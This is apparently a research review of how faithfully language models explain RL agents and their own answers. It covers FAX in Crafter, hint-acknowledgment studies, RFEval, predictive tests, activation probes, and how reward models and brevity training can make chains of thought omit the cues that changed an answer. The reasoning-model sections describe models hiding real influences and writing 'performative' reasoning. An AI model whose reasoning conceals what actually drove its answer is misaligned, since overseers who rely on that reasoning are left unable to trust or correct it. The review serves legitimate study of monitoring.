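Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, studied agents whose rules they had written themselves, so they knew the correct explanation of every move. In a simulated disaster, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while "Search" agents explore every room first. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain moves that either kind of agent would have made. An expert then checked 20 explanations for each kind:

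| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Strategy correct, Rescue agents | Strategy correct, Search agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the current situation | 70% | 0% |
| Examples of its states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| The path through a decision tree fitted to the agent | 90% | 90% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 explained both kinds of agent as if they were Rescue agents. That is the natural guess about a rescue team, so a score of 60% or 70% on the Rescue agents is weak evidence that GPT-4 based its explanations on the agents. Including the path corrected most of this error, although GPT-4 still identified the Search agents' immediate goal only 35% of the time. The path also comes from a stand-in model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it might not match how the agent decides.

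In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were 4 times higher with explanations based on the decision path than with no explanation, and 14 times higher than with explanations based on examples. So the explanations based on examples probably made predictions worse. Participants couldn't reliably spot false statements. Some noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the better one, because it could have been true of another agent.

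Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) found that GPT-4's summaries of agents agreed substantially with those of six experts. But an expert and a language model can agree and both be wrong if neither has seen the lamp and the mat apart.

### Three agents in one game

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a test in which knowing the task isn't enough. It uses Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player has to eat, drink, sleep and survive monsters while gathering materials and making tools (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*). To mine a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

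Standard Crafter gives a point the first time the player unlocks each of 22 achievements. Kim and colleagues instead trained three agents with different rewards and named them "diamond", "hoarder" and "pacifist". In one of their examples, two agents follow different decision rules but take the same action in the same situation, so the explanation "It is gathering materials for better tools" would sound right for either.

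The test has 41 scenarios, each made up of an agent, a moment in its play and a question, such as "Why does the model collect wood?" or "When will the model sleep?" To answer, a language model called Qwen3-32B can use four tools:

- An attribution tool called SHAP estimates Shapley values for the things the agent observes.
- An episode summary picks out moments of play, much as HIGHLIGHTS does.
- A counterfactual search looks for a small change to the situation that would change the agent's action.
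- A state editor changes chosen facts, such as how much wood the agent has or what is on a nearby square, then runs the agent and reports its action.

Kim and colleagues call counterfactuals and state editing "inherently faithful" because both methods run the agent and record what it does. SHAP and the episode summary can suggest what influences the agent's actions, but a claim based on them may be false.

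### Checking a claim before answering

Their method, FAX, has four stages:

1. The language model plans which tools to use and runs them.
2. It drafts an answer.
3. It splits the draft into separate claims and tests each one with up to three further tool calls. Only state editing and counterfactuals are available at this stage. Before each test, it has to write down which action would support the claim and which would count against it.
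4. It writes the final answer, keeping, qualifying or dropping each claim according to the results.

Suppose an agent stands beside a table, facing a tree. It has a wooden pickaxe and one stone but no wood, and it collects wood from the tree. The draft answer is that it collects wood because it needs some for a stone pickaxe, which takes one wood and one stone. The checks might go like this:

| Edit | Expected if the claim is true | What the agent does | Result |
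|---|---|---|---|
| Give it one wood | Makes a stone pickaxe | Makes a stone pickaxe | Supports the claim |
| Give it a stone pickaxe | Stops collecting wood | Collects wood | Counts against the claim |
| Turn a distant patch of grass to sand | Collects wood | Collects wood | An irrelevant change has no effect |

The final answer should be weaker than the draft. The agent makes a stone pickaxe when it has the wood, but it also collects wood when it already has the pickaxe, so it can't be collecting wood only to make the pickaxe. A model that stopped after the first edit would have kept the original claim.

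### Fluent answers that fail

To score an answer, Kim and colleagues use a language model as an evaluator:

1. The evaluator reads the answer and derives five predictions from it. Each consists of an edit and the action the agent should then take.
2. A program makes each edit and runs the agent.
3. A prediction is right if the agent takes exactly the predicted action, and the answer's score is the share of its predictions that were right.

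The table gives average scores from two evaluators of different sizes, along with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) each system processed per question. The main evaluator was Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the answers.

| System | Faithfulness, main evaluator | Faithfulness, smaller evaluator | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 | 506 |
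| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.17 | – |
| Language model that uses tools as it likes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5,958 |
| FAX without the checking stage | 0.17 | 0.16 | 14,855 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 | 38,663 |

The language model without tools and FAX without the checking stage both scored 0.99 for fluency, and full FAX scored 0.97. A reader therefore couldn't have picked out the more faithful answers by their fluency. Giving the language model tools barely raised its faithfulness score, but using them to test specific claims helped.

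To test whether any second look at the drafts would have helped, Kim and colleagues asked the model to reflect on the same drafts without running more tests. The results scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. These scores come from a separate round in which FAX scored 0.40 instead of 0.46, so a fair estimate of its advantage over reflection is 0.22. FAX did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios and worse in four. The model evidently couldn't find its errors by rereading, perhaps because the draft was already consistent with everything it knew about the game.

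### What a score of 0.46 means

FAX's score of 46% measures how well the evaluator predicted the agent's actions from FAX's answers, not how many statements in those answers were true. An answer might correctly say that the agent runs away from zombies, and the evaluator might still predict that it will go left when it goes up. The evaluator can also make a correct prediction from a false statement, if the agent takes the expected action for some other reason. Many statements are never tested, because the evaluator makes five predictions however long the answer is. Each prediction also covers only the agent's next action, which is a poor test of an answer to "What is the model's future plan?"

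Crafter has 17 actions, so picking one at random would be right about 6% of the time. The score of 0.46 is much better than chance, but someone relying on these answers would still be wrong more often than right.

A more serious problem is that each explanation determines the edits used to test it. Two systems answering the same question can be tested on different edits, and an answer that makes only safe claims may get easier ones. The scoring method builds on *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models' explanations of their own answers to questions. It measured how often predictions based on an explanation were right and, separately, how varied the questions were that the explanation applied to. The two were almost uncorrelated, so an explanation could do well on one and badly on the other. Kim and colleagues do rate answers for informativeness,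 but their evaluator judges how confident a reader would feel about making predictions, regardless of whether those predictions would be right.

FAX may have a further advantage because its final answer can include the results of its own checks, such as "with one wood, the agent makes a stone pickaxe". If the evaluator then picks the same edit, the prediction is almost certain to be right, but it shows only that FAX reported a result correctly. Kim and colleagues describe giving less weight to copied edits in their tests on tables of data, but not in Crafter, so some of the gain from 0.17 to 0.46 could come from repeated edits. Scoring the answers only on edits that FAX hadn't tried would show how much.

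An alternative is to test every explanation on the same situations. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, convert explanations into rules, such as "if speed is low and distance is high, accelerate", and compare the rules' actions with the agent's in recorded states. They also count the states that no rule covers and the conditions that appear under more than one action, so a vague explanation can't do well. The method works only for explanations that link conditions to actions, which excludes most answers to "why" questions. If two cues always occur together in the recorded states, it also can't show which one the agent responds to, whereas editing the states can.

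But edits can create situations that never occur in play. One question in the benchmark is whether the agent would craft another wooden pickaxe if the one it had disappeared. In Crafter, tools stay in the inventory and the player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, so an agent never has stone without also having a wooden pickaxe. If an edit removes the pickaxe but leaves the stone, the agent's response may be arbitrary, and the prediction could fail even though the explanation was right about ordinary play.

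The evaluator can make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's predictions about as well as people agreed with each other, but the task was to infer answers to questions, not to predict a game agent's next move. In Crafter, FAX's lead over the dashboard fell from 0.26 to 0.11 with the smaller evaluator. Kim and colleagues expected lower scores from a weaker model, and FAX still came first. But both evaluators are from the same family as the model that wrote the answers, so they may share some of its assumptions about how the game is played.

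Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the agent computes its actions. Suppose that giving the agent one wood makes it craft a stone pickaxe, as predicted. This shows that its action depended on how much wood it had, at least in that situation. The agent might be planning to reach a diamond, with a stone pickaxe as the next step, and it will need more wood later for an iron one. Or it might have two habits, crafting a stone pickaxe whenever it has the materials and collecting wood whenever it is facing a tree and can't craft anything. A planning agent and an agent with these habits could respond identically to all three edits in the example. Telling them apart might take an intervention inside the network, as in the Sokoban experiments. Kim and colleagues accept this limit. They define a faithful tool as one that gives a true answer about what the agent does after an edit, and they don't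 require it to fully explain the agent's mechanism or prove a general rule.

### Knowing the task instead of the model

Earlier research on conversational explanations mostly used simpler models that classify rows of data. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) reported that 73% of healthcare workers would choose their system over existing ones for understanding a model that predicts disease. This suggests that people liked the system, but it doesn't show that its explanations were faithful.

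Kim and colleagues ran several systems on three such data sets, about diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. They then removed from each data set the feature that people most expect to matter, retrained the models and repeated the test. These are the average faithfulness scores. Each model has only two possible outputs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| System | Original models | Models retrained without the expected feature |
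|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| TalkToModel | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FAX without the checking stage | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| FAX | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On the original models, the language model with no tools for examining them scored highest. It could do well by using general knowledge, for instance that high blood sugar goes with diabetes, because any good classifier will have learned the same thing. The checking stage made almost no difference.

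FAX came first on the retrained models, but the results are less tidy than the averages suggest. The score of the language model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.44 for reoffending but rose from 0.71 to 0.79 for diabetes, so removing one feature didn't reliably stop it from succeeding through general knowledge. (The paper is also inconsistent about this system. Its text gives the average as 0.68 and the reoffending score as 0.54, while the three scores in its table average 0.63, not 0.60.)

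An explanation that only describes sensible play is much less likely to succeed with the three Crafter agents, because no single description of sensible play fits all of them. A more direct check would be to score how well each explanation predicts the other two agents' actions. If an explanation of the hoarder predicted the pacifist's actions equally well, it would be describing the game rather than the hoarder.

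## Reasoning models: do they report what determined their answers?

A separate language model wrote the explanations of the Crafter agents. Many language models now also write out reasoning for their own answers before they reply, and it can run to several pages. The way these models learn doesn't ensure that this reasoning, known as a chain of thought, is a record of how the model reached its answer, although it reads like one.

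### A reward for the answer alone

Developers teach language models to reason in writing with problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. A round of training works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. The program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not.
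3. Training makes everything in the rewarded attempts more likely, including the reasoning, and everything in the others less likely.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, note that DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on rewards of this kind. R1 learned to express doubt, go back over mistakes and try other strategies, probably because such attempts more often ended in a correct answer.

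The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is a true account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose one model solves 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68 to get 408, while another retrieves 408 from memory and then writes the same working because solutions usually include it. Both earn a reward of 1, and so does an attempt with an error in its working that still ends with 408.

Unlike a saliency map, a chain of thought can be part of the mechanism it seems to describe. The model generates each new word using the ones it has already written, so an intermediate result in the text can determine the answer. The text can also have no effect on the answer, like a plan that a Sokoban network computes but does not use to choose its moves.

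### Planting a hint

Chua and Evans tested whether models mention something that changed their answer:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer, say A.
2. Ask it again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the answer changes to B, have another language model judge whether the reasoning attributes the change to the cue. Merely repeating the cue doesn't count.

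These are the percentages of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the cue:

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square that marked the right option in earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
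| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's starting network, acknowledged the professor cue only 7% of the time. The reasoning models did clearly better but still left out most of the influences. When the cue was a user objecting "Are you sure?", every model's acknowledgment rate was close to zero.

Some explanations that leave out the cue may be accurate, because models also changed their answers about 1–5% of the time through chance or small differences in wording. With a cue, the reasoning models typically changed 10–30% of their answers, so in the worst case half of those changes might have had nothing to do with the cue. Longer reasoning could also include more cues simply because it includes more of everything. Chua and Evans checked this with a score that penalizes false claims of influence, and the reasoning models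 still scored higher.

A later hint study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), also found that chains of thought often omit the hints that changed an answer. The study found that rewarding only correct answers made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

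The result also depends on how the cue reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, put the same cue in either the user's message or a tool's output, and varied whether it stated the user's preference or only implied it. Faithfulness varied with both, so a single percentage can't serve as a general measure of a model's faithfulness.

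Similar omissions occur without artificially planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a language model look for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. One prompt asked the model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity but didn't mention that the show was first on the list. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position strongly affected the choice. Popularity may also have contributed, and putting an obscure show first would test that.

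### Altering the reasoning

A chain of thought could mention every hint and still have no effect on the answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests for an effect by inserting flawed reasoning, written by OpenAI's o3 model, at the start of a model's own reasoning and letting the model continue. The flawed reasoning supports a particular wrong answer, and the test counts only cases where the model's original reasoning supported a different one.

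To pass, a model must meet two conditions. Its text must be coherent, which means that the reasoning and the answer support the same option, or that the model explains what was wrong when it changes sides. The insertion must also have an influence, which means that the model's new reasoning or its answer differs from the original. Suppose a model originally answered A and the inserted reasoning argues for B:

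| What the model writes after the insertion | Answer | Coherent? | Influenced? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the argument for B | B | yes | yes | yes |
| Argues for A without mentioning the flaw | A | no | no | no |
| Points out the flaw, then argues for A | A | yes | no | no |
| Argues for B, then gives A without explanation | A | no | yes | no |

Across 12 open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful by this definition. Qwen3-32B passed most often, at 73%, and Magistral-Small least often, at 26%. The pass rate averaged 24% for writing code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. In mathematics a model has to correct an error somewhere to get the right answer, and models often didn't mention the correction.

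The third row of the table shows a problem with the definition. A model fails if it openly corrects the flaw and returns to its original answer, even though a careful person would do the same. This probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because incoherence after the insertion was more common than a lack of influence. But a low score can partly reflect resistance to bad arguments.

The model also didn't write the inserted text. When the researchers tried a version of the test on closed models through ordinary conversation, the models often treated the inserted reasoning as something the user had written. Even in open models, where the text can be inserted directly into the model's reasoning, it may read unlike what the model usually writes. Like an edit to a Sokoban agent's activations, the test shows that the text can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what the model's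 own text does in ordinary use.

### Predicting the answer to a similar case

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a test that leaves the reasoning alone. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then has to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

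normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. This is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, a normalized gain of 34.7%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, normalized gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, which newer versions have since replaced. Most of the similar cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the impossible combinations of features that editing a record can create.

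But an explanation can help even if it comes from a different model. The researchers swapped in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5's in place of GPT-5's. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 points for all five families, so roughly nine-tenths of the predictive value came from reasons that another capable model could have given. The remainder suggests that models have a little special knowledge of their own decisions.

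Explanations can also mislead. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation, although some would have been wrong without it too. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car with failed brakes continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

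These figures are for explanations written for the user. The researchers also tested the Qwen models' chains of thought, which helped the predictors less. The chains of thought were over five times as long on average, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

Karvonen and colleagues got a much less favourable result with a similar test. Qwen3-8B had a gain of 29% on the medical and other records, but its explanations of its own surprising behaviour didn't help predictors at all. Neither did those of a far larger Qwen model. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. When a model classifies patients, the obvious reasons are often right. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so an obvious explanation was more likely to be wrong.

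The researchers also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models did this well, but a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The experiment therefore showed no sign of special self-knowledge, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage.

### How a model can pass one test and fail another

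Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for B without mentioning the professor, and the model then answers B because of that argument. The model fails the hint test, but it could pass RFEval because altering the argument would change its answer.

Suppose the hint settles the answer before the model starts writing, and the model writes that it is following the professor. It passes the hint test, but if someone inserts an argument for C into its reasoning, it may still answer B without explaining why, and so fail RFEval. Its original report was true, but the text had no effect on the answer.

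The prediction test also requires the model to behave consistently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues give the example of Olmo 3, an open model, judging whether patients had diabetes. At first it said yes to every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no to 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training for shorter reasoning, it said yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The normalized gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, mostly because the model's answers varied from one attempt to the next, and no explanation can make such answers predictable.

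Yet the same kind of training hardly changed scores on a hint test. In one set of tasks, the prompt revealed the user's opinions, and another language model judged whether the reasoning showed that these opinions had influenced the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08. Even very short reasoning often mentioned the user's views, because doing so takes only a sentence.

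### How training changes the reasoning

RFEval's results suggest that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. Han, Lee and Do compared versions of two small models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written examples, and it usually comes before reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of cases in which each version passed:

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
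|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| With reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | – |
| With both | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Han, Lee and Do attribute the falls to rewards based mainly on the format and the final answer. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning without fine-tuning lowered MiMo's score by less than a point, so it doesn't always cause a large fall. Part of the fall could also come from models getting better at rejecting bad arguments. A model rewarded for correct answers may learn to do this, and a model that sticks to its original answer usually fails this test.

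*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the opposite trend for the Olmo 3 family. The predictive value of the models' explanations rose over the later stages of training, and the largest reasoning model reached its highest value, 34.3%, after extended reinforcement learning. Both results can be right, because a model's explanations can come to predict its decisions better even as the model becomes less likely to follow inserted reasoning.

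#### Pressure to be brief

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers also train models to reason more briefly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three ways to do this on three small models. One cuts off the text at a fixed limit and scores only the text before the limit. Another states a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for missing it. The third rewards correct attempts for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

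The predictive value of the reasoning fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Changes in predictive value correlated much more strongly with changes in the model's consistency (0.87) than with changes in the reasoning's length (0.46), so length wasn't the main reason for the drop. With the third method, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and its normalized gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Severe compression did hide some influences. The researchers added misleading claims to medical questions, such as that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer. With the smallest length target, the reasoning revealed the influence of these claims much less often, and Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Sometimes its reasoning still mentioned the claim but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma", so a reader would not learn that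 the claim had changed the answer.

#### A preference for silence

Developers often also train language models with a reward model, which may score the reasoning as well as the answer. Chua and Evans wondered whether this could teach models to leave out their real reasons. They collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer because of the same cue, where only one response acknowledged the cue. A program that checks answers would give both the same reward. They then asked GPT-4o to rate how well each response followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the one that didn't acknowledge the cue higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model that wrote them. Always choosing the shorter response would have picked that one even more often, 69% to 82% of the time.

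A reward model is given only the response, so it can't detect that the cue changed the answer. It may score "I'll go with the professor" as a mistake or as weak reasoning, and give a confident argument a higher score. Training can then amplify this preference, as it could with the reward model that favoured lists.

Training can make a model less likely to acknowledge a cue even if no one intends it to hide anything. Suppose a model initially acknowledges a cue in half its answers, and the reward model scores the version that omits the cue 0.9 points higher, which corresponds to preferring it 71% of the time. If λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, is 1, the ideal policy acknowledges the cue in 29% of its answers. If λ is 0.1, it does so in about one in 8,000. If the reward depended only on correctness, both versions would score the same and the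 rate would stay at 50%.

This might help explain why the models without reasoning training did so badly on the hint test, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-4o stood in for reward models that Chua and Evans couldn't examine, and they didn't train a policy on its ratings. A model can also learn by imitation to acknowledge cues. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, while the original Llama model almost never did.

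### Comparing the reasoning with the activations

Researchers can also check whether a model's activations reveal its answer before its reasoning does. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at many points in the reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the activations so far, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far.

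On questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the immediate answer were accurate from the start, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning lagged somewhat behind the probe even on the harder science questions.

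Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model continues it as if the answer were still open. This fairly describes some of the text, but the stated reasons can still be true when the model delays stating its answer. It might have a likely answer early on and then check it.

Other experiments test whether a model has decided on an answer before its reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe for yes-or-no questions. It averages the activations just before the reasoning on questions the model later answers "yes", then subtracts the same average for "no". If activations on new questions point along this difference when the model later answers "yes", the answer was already partly readable from the activations before the reasoning began.

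Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. Sometimes the probe could predict this before the model had written a word. They then pushed the activations along the direction for the decision, which reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task. The reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. This intervention is better evidence than the probe alone because it shows that a change inside the network can determine both the action and the reasons given for it. But a strong push may put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

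A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may also be detecting only the next name the model will write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines puzzles in which the model's reasoning names several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer, using the same activations, was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. However, when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate, which fits Boppana and colleagues' results on similar questions.

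*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations recorded after the reasoning may contain information copied from it. If a probe of those activations agrees with the stated reason, this doesn't show that the reason was present before the reasoning.

### What a model can't work out silently

If a model can't find an answer without writing out the steps, some of the computation has to pass through the text, so there is good reason to think that such reasoning is at least partly faithful. In Han, Kim and Jeon's puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8% of the time when it answered immediately, no better than chance, and 51.1% when it reasoned first. Boppana and colleagues found similar evidence with science questions, where the probe couldn't identify the answer until the model had done much of its reasoning. They also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses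 where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, which suggests that they aren't just a style of writing.

Chua and Evans suggest that this need to write things down could also make models more open about hints. A model that writes "the professor chose D" can weigh the professor's expertise against its other evidence. If this leads to more correct answers, training will reinforce mentioning the hint, even though nobody is rewarding openness.

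But this argument covers only work that the model can't do without writing it out, which may include long calculations. Favouring the first show on a list or giving way when a user objects takes very little computation, so these influences can easily be missing from the text.

Incomplete reasoning can still help predict a model's answers. Before Olmo 3 was trained to be brief, its reasoning about diabetes gave glucose as the main factor, which was enough to predict most of the model's answers. But the reasoning was misleading for two patients who differed only in their genetic risk. For the first, it described genetic risk as unimportant, and the model answered no. All three predictors therefore expected no for the second patient, but the model answered yes.
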